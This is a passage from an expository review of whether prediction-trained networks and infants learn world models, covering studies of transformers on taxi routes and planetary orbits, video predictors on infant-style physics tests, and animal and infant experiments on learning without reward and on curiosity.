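Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on sequences produced by two artificial agents that respond to each other. Each network kept its beliefs about the two agents in separate parts of its activity, which takes fewer dimensions than a joint belief. If one agent has 3 possible states and the other has 9, counting its pending action, a joint belief needs 3 × 9 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while two separate beliefs need 2 + 8 = 10. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence moved the network's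 predictions about 98 per cent of the way to correct predictions for the new belief. This didn't work for every process they tried.

A baby watching her hand and a ball would benefit from representing them separately, because the number of possible combinations of their states grows quickly with the number of objects. Ehrlich and colleagues also found that this separation can break down when the learner receives only a coarser version of what the agents do, and a baby's senses also leave things out.

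All these processes are artificial and have few hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether the same geometry appears for the hidden variables of ordinary language, such as what a pronoun refers to. Its search of the language model Gemma-2-9B produced 13 candidates for closer study.

### New York without a coherent map

The strongest evidence against a simple link between prediction and world models comes from networks that predict very well. Vafa and colleagues (2024) turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions, each giving a start, a destination and then the turns, such as north or east. They trained a transformer to predict the next turn without ever giving it the real map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

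The model did extremely well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn it predicted was possible, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection in at least 91 per cent of cases. The version trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

Vafa and colleagues then tested two properties that a real map would guarantee. First, two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations. The network trained on shortest routes had a precision of only 0.10 on this test, where a true map would score 1, so it failed to treat such routes as having reached the same place. Second, routes that reach different situations should differ in at least some of their continuations. The network found only 20 per cent of the continuations that distinguish one situation from another.

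The researchers reconstructed a street map from the network's routes, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. To check whether a few errors could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate and reconstructed a map from those. That map was much closer to the real one.

The network's bad map led to more invalid routes when it was forced to take detours. The researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one, as a road closure might. Without detours, 99 per cent of its routes were valid. This fell to 69 per cent with detours at 1 per cent of turns, and to 8 per cent with detours at 10 per cent of turns.

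A network trained on random wandering did far better. Almost all its routes were still valid when half the turns were detours, and it passed the test of telling different situations apart, though it still failed half the time to recognise when two situations were the same. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so the network is trained on the full set of possible moves.

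Klindt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the robot arm. Their network represented the arm much better when it learned from random movements than from purposeful ones, and they recommend that learners explore in something like a random walk. If this carries over to infants, a baby may learn more about her body from aimless kicking and waving than from skilled movement, because aimless movement takes her into situations that skilled movement avoids.

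### Planets without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested a case where the correct world model is Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the positions of the planets. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in those positions, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to output this force, giving it the true answers for a small sample. This should have been easy if the network had already been using something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the predicted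 forces. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same program recovered the correct law when it was given forces predicted by a model with access to the true masses, positions and speeds.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. It had learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could hardly compute distances, let alone forces.

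Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, on simpler simulated orbits. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up and send the planet into its sun. These networks predicted better, but they still didn't learn Newton's law. When a network could use the last 100 positions, a linear readout explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit and about 90 per cent of the variation in the force. Johannes Kepler also described orbits as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them.

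The force appeared almost perfectly, at 99.9 per cent, only when the network was limited to the last two positions. Two positions are enough for Newton's law, since they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but they make it hard to fit an ellipse instead.

The network that used ellipses also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less affected by noise. So a failure to minimise the loss does not explain why it learned the wrong law. Every planet in the training data stayed on one ellipse while the network observed it, so predicting its path did not require representing the force. The two kinds of model would make different predictions if something knocked a planet off course. A model that uses the force could continue from the new position and speed, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would predict wrongly until most of those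 positions came from the new orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

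## How video predictors do on tests made for infants

Liu and colleagues did not test their networks on a planet knocked off its elliptical orbit. Developmental psychologists test infants with events like this, which break the usual course of things, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Researchers now give similar tests to networks trained to predict video, to find out whether the networks expect objects to follow rules or have only learned what videos usually look like.

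### Prediction error in place of looking time

Psychologists call tests like the one with the swinging screen violation-of-expectation tests. A network has no looking time, so researchers use its prediction error instead. They prepare two clips that match except for one event. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen in both clips and come out again in only one. The network receives a few frames and predicts the ones that follow, and the researchers measure how far the prediction was from the actual frames. They repeat this all along the clip and average the results:

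surprise = average of |predicted frames − actual frames| over the whole clip

The network passes a pair if the impossible clip has the higher average. Guessing would pass half the pairs. "Surprise" is only a name for this average, and the network isn't trained on the test.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Meta's V-JEPA, which predicts its own descriptions of frames instead of their pixels. V-JEPA passed 98 per cent of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simulated clips in which objects may vanish, jump or change shape. It passed 66 per cent on GRASP, another simulated set that adds support, gravity and collisions, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes.

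The researchers compared it with VideoMAEv2, which fills in hidden pixels, and with two language-based models that can take video as input, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language-based models don't produce a prediction error for video, so the researchers asked them which clip was impossible. All three did only slightly better than networks with random weights. Those untrained networks passed 58 per cent of the GRASP pairs about support, so the clips in some of those pairs must differ in ways that have nothing to do with physics.

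V-JEPA did better on some tests than on others. A smaller version passed 98 per cent of the pairs about support in GRASP and 86 per cent of those about object permanence in IntPhys. It was not reliably better than untrained networks on collisions, or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. V-JEPA also could not solve some of the filmed tests, because they depended on an earlier scene, such as one showing whether a cup had a bottom, and it handles only three or four seconds of video at a time.

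Garrido and colleagues also trained V-JEPA on less video. With only 128 hours of tutorial videos, it still passed over 70 per cent of pairs for every property in IntPhys. Those 128 hours are about 13 days of a child's waking life, but the network processed each hour about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video. Training only on short clips of particular movements, such as throwing something, left the network close to chance. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by about five points. A network with 115 million weights still scored over 85 per cent.

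They conclude that a learner can acquire intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. This would answer Spelke's argument that babies need principles about objects before they can learn from watching them, but only if the test measures knowledge of objects. One reason to doubt that it does is that the researchers varied how much video V-JEPA saw before predicting, then reported its score at the best amount for each property. They acknowledge that infants get no such adjustment. With one fixed amount, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance.

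Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, raise a more serious doubt. An object that teleports breaks the laws of physics, but it also makes the picture change in an unusual way. To separate the two, they mirrored clips left to right, turned them upside down or played them backwards. All three changes keep the basic statistics of movement. Mirroring also keeps the physics, but the other two may violate the laws of gravity or momentum. On GRASP, V-JEPA's error rose for upside-down and backward clips but not for mirrored ones, as it should. On IntPhys the pattern was reversed. This casts more doubt on the 98 per cent score on IntPhys than on the lower score on GRASP.

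### A harder version

Several of the same researchers then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 clips have realistic lighting and backgrounds, objects stay hidden for longer, and the camera sometimes moves. The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is impossible with the brick and normal without it. A network whose error rises whenever a ball changes course will therefore get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong.

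People rated single clips for plausibility, and the majority view of three raters was right 96 per cent of the time. The networks did barely better than guessing, even though the score reported for most of them was the best from about a dozen settings. They included V-JEPA 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Cosmos, which was built to generate video.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
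| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | 96.4% |

Bordes and colleagues think limited memory is part of the reason. The clips last about ten seconds, and the video predictors typically take 16 to 32 frames at once. If those frames are close together, the model's input may no longer include an object's disappearance by the time the object should reappear. If they are spread over the whole clip, the movement between them becomes jerky and hard to predict. Limited memory would explain failures with hidden objects, but V-JEPA also had trouble with collisions in full view.

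### What raises the error

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, asked what V-JEPA 2's prediction error responds to. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Two of the four outcomes are physically impossible: stopping over the gap and falling through the platform.

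V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. As a result, it looked as if it understood physics in the gap test but not in the platform test. Baillargeon's five-month-olds did better with the swinging screen, because their reaction depended on whether a box stood in the screen's way.

Hristov and colleagues then judged each clip separately, classifying it as impossible if its error was above a fixed threshold. This method was right 54 per cent of the time and flagged about 69 per cent of the normal clips, including every one in which a ball came to rest on the platform. In another experiment, they replaced real clips with a single repeated frame. The average error went up, although a frozen picture should be very easy to predict. The error went down when they shifted the colours of a whole clip. A single clip's error therefore depends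 on more than physics, which is why the matched pairs matter so much.

Even with matched pairs, averaging over the picture can hide the event. Some versions of V-JEPA divide each pair of frames into 196 patches. If an impossible event raises the error by 0.07 in four of these patches, the average over the picture rises by only 0.0014. If the error in the background is also 0.002 lower per patch in the impossible clip than in the possible one, the impossible clip gets the lower average error.

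Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches and moments where each impossible event becomes visible, then measured a model's error there and over the whole picture. The model was a version of V-JEPA partway through training on BabyView, the recordings from children's head cameras, and the test had 150 pairs of clips. Both measurements were right on 47 pairs and both were wrong on 60. The local one alone was right on 24, and the global one alone on 19. Measuring the error locally therefore raised the score only from 66 pairs to 71, which is still less than half.

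Switching from the global to the local measure made more difference to other networks. On clips about whether objects move continuously, a network trained on a different set of child recordings scored about 80 per cent with the global measure and 54 per cent with the local one, so most of its apparent success did not come from the impossible event. V-JEPA, trained on a large collection of internet video, rose from about 68 to 73 per cent. In some clips, the error around the object was larger for the possible event than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect that this happens when the object moves only in the possible clip, but they have not tested it. Infant researchers have a similar problem. Xu and Cai cite an eye-tracking study in which infants' looking at particular regions showed a reaction that did not appear in total looking time.

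### Physics inside the networks

A network could encode more about physics than its average error shows. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 to tell possible from impossible clips in the original IntPhys. In the early layers, the probes did little better than guessing. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent, then fell again towards the output. The jump came at the same relative depth in three sizes of V-JEPA 2. The largest VideoMAEv2, which learned by filling in missing pixels, showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not show it reliably.

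Joseph and colleagues also used simulated clips of a single ball to study how the network represents motion. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the depth where the jump occurred. The probes for direction and for possibility relied on nearly perpendicular patterns of activity, which overlapped no more than random ones would. This is evidence against V-JEPA 2 working like a physics program, which would keep a record of the ball's direction and use it to judge whether the next moment was possible.

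The two abilities shared some attention heads, which compare nearby patches at nearby moments. Blocking these short-range comparisons across time cut accuracy at telling possible clips from impossible ones from 78 to 52 per cent, while accuracy at naming objects in photographs fell only from 34 to 30. This partly supports the premise about reuse, because the network reuses a computation. But it doesn't seem to reuse one description of the ball for different judgements, as a compact world model would.

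On IntPhys 2, scores depend on the kind of probe used to read a network's activity. Hristov and colleagues' simple probes scored 58 per cent with V-JEPA 2 and 49 per cent with VideoMAEv2. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), probes that could combine information across time scored 78 per cent with V-JEPA 2 and 76 per cent with the pixel-trained VideoMAE, roughly twice what simple probes scored in the same study. Shuffling the frames lowered both scores by about 24 points, so the order of events mattered. As with the first probes of Othello-GPT, some of this success may come from the probes themselves, so these scores are an upper estimate of what the networks encode.

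### Training on a child's view

Learning from what children see, rather than from internet video, does not seem to help video predictors on IntPhys 2. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing. In the same comparison, V-JEPA 2 scored 52 per cent after training on more than 1.7 million hours of video, V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54, and a VideoMAE trained on SAYCam scored 53.

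Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount or kind of video may not be enough, and that learners may also need data about actions and movement. Children get such data when they match what they see to how they have just moved. Cameras that also record acceleration, as BabyView's do, would supply some of it.

The experiment is weak evidence against child-view video in particular. When every network scores close to 50 per cent, the test can't show which training was better. The SAYCam network also had far less training. By Xu and Cai's count, it processed about 470,000 short clips, including repeats, while each of Garrido and colleagues' networks processed about 276 million, almost 600 times as many. Su and colleagues did check that the loss had levelled off, and they stopped early to avoid overfitting. Xu and Cai trained their own network on BabyView with about 2.7 million clips, and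 it still scored near 50 per cent on one set of infant-style tests and in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys.

### Nearly identical scenes with opposite futures

All these tests measure how a network reacts to an event that has already happened. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a network can predict the event. Two almost identical pictures show a box near the edge of a table. In one, the box's centre of mass is just inside the edge, so it stays, and in the other it is just past the edge, so the box falls.

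Each scene has a margin m, such as the distance of the box's centre of mass past the edge, and

the event happens if m > 0

The two scenes in a pair lie at −δ and +δ, equally far from the tipping point. The 300 pairs cover 25 tasks with dominoes, seesaws, balls and pipes, poured water and so on. Half of the pairs are simulated, and the rest are realistic pictures, mostly edited photographs or staged images, with some filmed scenes.

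A video model receives one picture and a neutral sentence naming the possible outcomes, and it generates a video. Two other AI models then identify the outcome in the video. A pair of pictures counts as solved only if both find the right outcome in the video for each picture. Guessing would solve 25 per cent of pairs, and always showing the same outcome would solve none, because the two pictures in a pair have different right outcomes.

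Luo and colleagues tested 11 video models. The best, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3 per cent of the realistic pairs and 5.3 per cent of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3 per cent. No model did better on the simulated pairs, and none solved any simulated pair with the box.

Most of these failures were systematic, as the models tended to produce the same outcome for each kind of scene. Among the pairs with a clear outcome, they showed the same outcome for both pictures in 72 per cent of realistic pairs and 89 per cent of simulated ones. The strict scoring also lowered the results, because a video counts as wrong if the two judges disagree or find it unclear. One of the judges agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of a sample of videos, so the readings contain errors. But strictness doesn't explain the main result, because for Gemini Omni Flash, both judges read a clear outcome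 from both videos in 112 of the 150 simulated pairs, and in 100 of these the two outcomes were the same.

The other two parts of the test check whether models respond specifically to the tipping point. In one, Luo and colleagues used four scenes, at −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ. Each step moves the box by the same distance, but only the middle step changes the outcome. The video models changed their prediction about as often on the outer steps as on the middle one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answers in words, changed its prediction on 61 per cent of middle steps and 15 per cent of outer ones. In the other part, the researchers moved the box through 30 positions from one side of the tipping point to the other. The predictions of the three video models they tested hardly changed, while two vision-language models switched from one outcome to the other, though somewhat too early.

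To find the cause, the researchers gave the video models the correct outcome in the prompt. Gemini Omni Flash's score rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent, so it can usually draw the right outcome when told what it is. They also gave the pictures to Gemini 4 Argon, another vision-language model. It solved 87 per cent of the realistic pairs from the picture alone, but was right on only 38 per cent of the scenes closest to the tipping point in the 30-position test. When it could write programs to measure distances in the picture, it solved 93 per cent of the realistic pairs and made three mistakes in the 480 pictures of the position test. Adding a physics simulation changed only 4 of 761 answers.

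The pictures therefore contain enough information, and the physics is easy once you know the right distance. The video models either don't extract that distance or don't use it to predict what happens next. Luo and colleagues studied models that generate video, so their results don't show whether a system like V-JEPA, which doesn't generate pictures, would have the same problem.

### Objective, scale, data or averaging

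Garrido and colleagues' first results suggested that a model's score depended on what it was trained to predict. V-JEPA predicted descriptions and did well, while VideoMAEv2 predicted pixels and did badly. But Cosmos, which Bordes and colleagues class with the pixel predictors, scored 85 per cent on the same test, and the largest VideoMAEv2 contains information about impossible events. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes of video generators scored between about 55 and 68 per cent on IntPhys 2, about the same as probes of networks built to represent video. Predicting descriptions probably helps, but much less than the first comparison suggested. The vision-language model's success with the box suggests that learning to predict pictures is a poor way to learn to read that particular distance, but it doesn't count against prediction in general, because a vision-language model also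 learns a great deal by predicting text.

Larger models sometimes do better. When V-JEPA had to judge single clips of the original IntPhys instead of pairs, the large version had an error rate of 19 per cent on object permanence, compared with 40 per cent for a smaller version and 24 per cent for people. On The Flip Test, however, the largest of three Cosmos models scored 13.7 per cent, and the other two scored 10.3 and 10.7 per cent. Another video model scored 14 per cent both before and after extra training in reasoning. These results give no reason to expect that a somewhat larger model of the same kind would come close to solving the test.

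The data seem a more likely cause. Most objects in videos stand well inside the edges of tables and stay there. If one clip in 1,000 shows a box tipping over by itself, a model that always predicts that boxes stay will be right 999 times. It has the same weakness as the program that picks legal Connect 4 moves without looking at the board. Adding other kinds of data has brought only small gains so far. In *Time-JEPA* (2026), training on physical measurements over time raised the score on GRASP to 57.8 per cent, 2.2 points higher than further training on video alone did. Luo and colleagues suggest training on their pairs, which would make the rare cases common, but they haven't tried it.

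Averaging the error over the whole picture could cause problems in both testing and training. In a test, it can hide a small event, as Xu and Cai found, though their child-trained network still failed when the error was measured at the right place. During training, it gives little weight to small things, such as the ball in front of the patterned wall. This is a weaker explanation for the box, where the problem is that falls are rare. The two starting pictures differ only slightly, but a falling box changes a large part of the following frames, so predicting the wrong outcome produces a large error whenever a box does fall.

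Babies meet these rare cases by handling things. A baby who keeps pushing a cup towards the edge of her tray sees a series of nearly identical scenes, but after the last one the cup falls. She also knows how far she pushed. V-JEPA did worst on cases where objects interact, and Garrido and colleagues suggest that a learner may have to act on objects to learn this. Two other studies give some indirect support. Aw and colleagues' child-trained network, which had to predict what a moving hand would do to objects, got most of their simple physics cases right. Hristov and colleagues found that three networks trained with actions made larger errors when given the wrong action, so the networks had learned to use the actions. But changes of colour also raised their errors, so the error was still not a clean measure of physics.

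Handling objects can't be the full explanation either. Infants only a few months old have watched far more objects than they have moved, yet they already look longer when a precariously perched box fails to fall. A direct test would be to train two copies of a network on the same tables and boxes, one that only watches and one that chooses what to push, and then show both such a box.

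## Whether this learning needs reward

The premise that this learning needs no external reward combines two claims, that a learner can learn from its data without reward and that it can get the right data without reward. The second claim matters for a network that chooses what to push, because it needs some way of choosing, which a network that only watches does not. A baby could learn how objects move purely by prediction, but if she turned towards them only because she likes bright colours and the people who hold the toys, reward would still determine how many objects she saw.

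Besides the loss and external reward, a learner may use *intrinsic reward*, a score that it computes from its own learning and uses to choose what to do. Prediction error can serve as both a loss, which changes the learner's predictions so that the error shrinks, and an intrinsic reward, which changes its behaviour so that it meets more errors. For example, a child who is wrong about what is in a cupboard can learn from the mistake, and the mistake can also lead her to open another cupboard.

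### Rats in a maze without food

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists thought animals learned only when their actions were rewarded. Edward Tolman disagreed, and in 1930 he and Charles Honzik tested the idea on three groups of hungry rats in a difficult maze, an experiment described in Ormrod's *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (2008). Some rats found food at the end every day, some never did, and some found it only from the eleventh day. If learning required food, the late-fed rats should have begun learning only on day 11, as the always-fed rats had on day 1. Instead, they soon made as few wrong turns as the always-fed rats, and then slightly fewer. Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats' behaviour hardly showed it until they had a reason to hurry.

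Those who think this learning needs reward can point out that the unfed rats also improved a little. *Tell me why* notes that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. That reward could have taught the rats the route, and the food could then have made them use it.

A better test removes the rats from places unrelated to the exit. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes such a test by Karn and Munn in another maze. The experimenters let one group explore for a fixed time each day, then removed each rat from wherever it was. These rats later learned the way to food faster than rats that had never explored. Rats whose exploration always ended at the future food site learned faster still.

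Menezes and colleagues explain both results with a successor representation, a table M that records how often the learner expects to visit each place from where it is now, with later visits counting for less. The learner fills in the table by correcting its own predictions about where it will be, so it doesn't need food. The value of a place s is then

value(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward at each place s′. Suppose a passage runs from A through B to C, and each further step reduces the weight of a visit by a tenth. From A, the weight of C is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. While there is no food, every value is zero and no direction is better than another. When the rat finds food worth 5 at C, the value of A jumps to 4.05. The rat has had to learn only one new number.

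In their simulations, agents explored for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials with reward. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped much more than random exploration or exploration that ended somewhere else. The table depends on the agent's habits as well as the maze's layout, because it predicts where the agent will go if it keeps behaving as it has. So these agents needed no reward to learn, but how much their learning helped later depended on where they had gone.

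Latent learning is also weaker evidence for a map in the head than Tolman hoped. In a separate experiment, he blocked the path his rats knew and offered them 18 others. The one they chose most often seemed to be a direct route to the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* examined 46 attempts to repeat this, and only a few found the preference for the shortcut. This leaves open how much of the layout the rats had learned, but it doesn't affect the maze experiments of 1930.

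### Mouse visual cortex with and without reward

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025, *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*) recorded about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice to see what unrewarded experience changes in the brain. Each mouse ran on a ball surrounded by screens that showed one of two virtual corridors. Pieces of a photograph of leaves covered the walls of one corridor, and pieces of a photograph of circles the walls of the other. Some mice were thirsty and could get a drop of water by licking after a sound in one of the corridors. Other mice ran through the same corridors and heard the same sound, but never got water there.

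The researchers measured how well each neuron told the corridors apart with

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

where μ is the neuron's average response in each corridor and σ is how much that response varies. A neuron with average responses of 1.3 and 1.0, and a variation of 1 in both corridors, has a d′ of 0.3, which was just enough to count as selective.

After about two weeks, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, towards the middle of the brain. The increase was similar in mice that got water and mice that did not. Mice that had seen only striped walls showed no such increase, so running in virtual reality did not cause it. Later, the mice also saw a different piece of the leaf photograph. The cortex of both groups came to separate the two leaf patterns more sharply, although the difference had no consequence for mice that never got water.

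The clearest difference between the groups was further forward in the visual cortex. In rewarded mice, one set of neurons became more active as the mouse went down the water corridor and became inactive when the water came. This activity began several seconds before the first lick, which is consistent with a prediction of reward. The researchers did not find this activity in the unrewarded mice.

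In a further experiment, 11 mice ran through textured corridors without reward for ten days before being trained with water rewards. On the first day they had to lick for water, these mice licked differently in the two corridors, while mice that had no practice, or had practised in striped corridors, did not. All the groups did well by the end of the five days of training, so the advantage was in how quickly they learned, as it was for May and colleagues' networks that practised on retinal waves.

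This is strong evidence that the visual cortex of adult mice learns from what it sees without external reward, but much weaker evidence that it learns by predicting. The network that Passi and colleagues trained also formed useful visual features, but by compressing pictures. Zhong and colleagues leave the learning rule open. When they swapped sections of the leaf corridor, rewarded mice licked about as much as before, and neural responses in both groups followed the pieces of wall to their new positions. This suggests that the mice had learned what the walls looked like, and not only what came next. To test for prediction, researchers could show one group the pieces in a fixed order and another group the same pieces in a new order on every run. Only a learner that predicts should benefit from the fixed order.

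Counting selective neurons can also miss an effect of reward. *How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same recordings, describes the activity of thousands of neurons as a sum of a few shared patterns. After learning, this description took an average of 3 patterns for rewarded mice and 4.17 for unrewarded mice. The two strongest patterns accounted for 90.1 per cent of the explained variation in rewarded mice and 78.6 per cent in unrewarded mice. These strong patterns also distinguished leaves from circles in rewarded mice, whereas in unrewarded mice the difference between leaves and circles was mostly in the weaker patterns.

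This evidence suggests that a mouse learns to tell the corridors apart by seeing them, and that reward makes the difference more prominent in the cortex. But the reanalysis covers only three mice in each group. The rewarded mice were also thirsty, and they may have sniffed or moved their whiskers more as they waited for water, which could also have changed cortical activity.

### The kittens in the carousel

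All the rats and mice moved by themselves, so those experiments could not test whether moving matters. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this in 1963 with kittens that had grown up in the dark. For three hours a day, they put pairs of kittens in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then put each kitten on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just under one side and an apparent drop under the other. Only the kittens that had walked told the two sides apart.

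Prediction alone could produce this difference, without any reward. When the walking kitten's brain sent a command to step forward, its view changed in a matching way. The riding kitten's view changed when the other kitten walked, whatever its own legs were doing. If the signal x in the two-weight chain is the command to step, the walking kitten's errors all push the weights the same way. The riding kitten's errors push them up at one moment and down at the next, so no circuit linking steps to changes in view would form.

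Critics suggested that riding had taught the kittens not to respond to what they saw. In 1970 Hein, Held and a colleague let kittens use one eye while they walked and the other while an apparatus carried them. The kittens then passed the visual cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other. A general reluctance to respond would have made them fail with both eyes.

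Attention is harder to rule out. The experiment has been difficult to repeat, and in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues found that some kittens that never walked could still learn to see depth. These kittens either watched toy cars race round a track or could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. The researchers found no such learning in other kittens that had similar amounts of light but less to attend to. Perhaps the riding kittens in the original experiment failed to learn because they were bored, rather than because they didn't walk. Moving and watching something interesting are then both ways to get useful data. In both cases the kitten's own activity affects what it learns, but neither experiment shows what makes a kitten walk or watch.

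### What infants choose to look at

*The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) used when infants looked away to find out which events they prefer to watch. In the first experiment, infants of seven and eight months watched a box rise and fall on a screen, sometimes with a toy behind it. For some boxes the toy was nearly always there, and for others it came and went. Each display continued until the infant looked away for more than a second.

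The researchers used a simple statistical model to calculate how predictable each event was, given what the infant had seen so far. They defined its complexity as

complexity = −log₂(probability of the event)

Suppose the model starts with one imaginary case of the toy being there and one of it being absent. After ten real appearances, it assigns a probability of 11/12 to another appearance, which has a complexity of 0.13 bits, and 1/12 to the toy being missing, which has a complexity of 3.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away from events with very low or very high complexity. They looked away least at around 1.25 bits, a probability of about 0.42.

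The effect was small in this experiment. The researchers estimated that an event two standard deviations from the average complexity raised the chance of looking away by about 23 per cent. In a second experiment, with three boxes on the screen, an event equally far from the average nearly tripled that chance.

These infants looked away from very surprising events, while infants in violation-of-expectation tests look longer at them. The two findings may be compatible if infants care about how much they can learn from an event rather than how surprising it is. They could learn something new about a toy by watching it pass through a wall, but they learn much less when a toy is missing from its box for no reason.

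An experiment by Poli and colleagues separated surprise from learning. de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, describe it and follow up the infants. Eight-month-olds saw a shape appear in the middle of a screen and then in one of four corners, usually the same one. The researchers calculated the information gain of each event, which is how far it should change an observer's beliefs about where the shape appears:

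information gain = Σ (new probability) × log₂(new probability / old probability)

where the sum runs over the four corners. At the start each corner has a probability of 25 per cent. If the shape appears in the top left, that corner might rise to 40 per cent and the others fall to 20, a gain of 0.078 bits. Now suppose that the shape has appeared 20 times, five times in each corner. On its next appearance the event is exactly as surprising as the first one, at 2 bits, but the probability of its corner rises only from 25 to 28 per cent. The gain is 0.003 bits, less than a twentieth as much.

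Information gain was a better predictor of how long the infants looked than surprise or predictability. They tended to look away once they had little more to learn from a sequence. In the follow-up, infants who adjusted their looking more closely to the information had higher IQ scores at age three and a half, but the researchers changed both their measure of looking and their statistical model after registering their plan.

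Infants do not always learn better when they choose what to learn about. In *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning*, Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2025) showed unfamiliar objects to 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months. Some heard an object's name once they had looked at it for 0.7 seconds. Others heard the names in an order that another infant had chosen, or in a random order. All three groups learned the words better than chance, and the infants who chose did no better than the others.

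The researchers had planned to stop early if the evidence became strong in either direction, but they continued to the maximum of 25 infants in each group, so the evidence for no difference was probably not overwhelming. In earlier work, infants who pointed at an object remembered what an adult then told them about it better than infants who were taught about objects they had not picked. Pointing may be a clearer sign of interest than looking for 0.7 seconds. The choice in the word experiment was also narrow, since every object on the screen was new and had a name to learn. In a kitchen, a baby chooses among objects that differ widely in how much she can learn from them.

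### The dark room

Infants who turn away from what they can already predict are not trying to minimize their prediction error. A learner with that goal could stay in a dark, quiet room and predict that nothing will change. Its error would stay near zero, but it would learn almost nothing about the world.

This thought experiment is an objection to theories that explain what animals do, as well as what they learn, by the reduction of prediction error. The objection applies to Nagai's account of helping if that account has to cover all behaviour, because an infant could also remove the mismatch by closing her eyes. It doesn't apply to the claim that a learner can learn from given data without reward, since a baby who doesn't control what she sees can't choose the dark. It also doesn't apply to Pope and Turner, because they leave the choice of what to do to a separate reward system.

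Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied to the objection in 2012. They argued that animals come with expectations about their lives, including light, food and company. A dark room would violate these expectations, so an animal in one would have a large prediction error and leave.

This reply works only if time in the dark room can't change the animal's expectation of food. A learner that spent days hungry in the dark would normally come to expect hunger. For the animal to leave, its expectation of food has to persist whatever the evidence against it, and the animal has to keep acting until the expectation comes true. The reply therefore keeps a single principle for learning and action, but it includes among the predictions one that works much like a reward for food.

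Another reply is that the learner should reduce its error over its whole life, not just now. If it will have to leave the room one day, it would do better to learn about the house first. This gives it a reason to explore, but it also needs a way to estimate which actions it will learn most from.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

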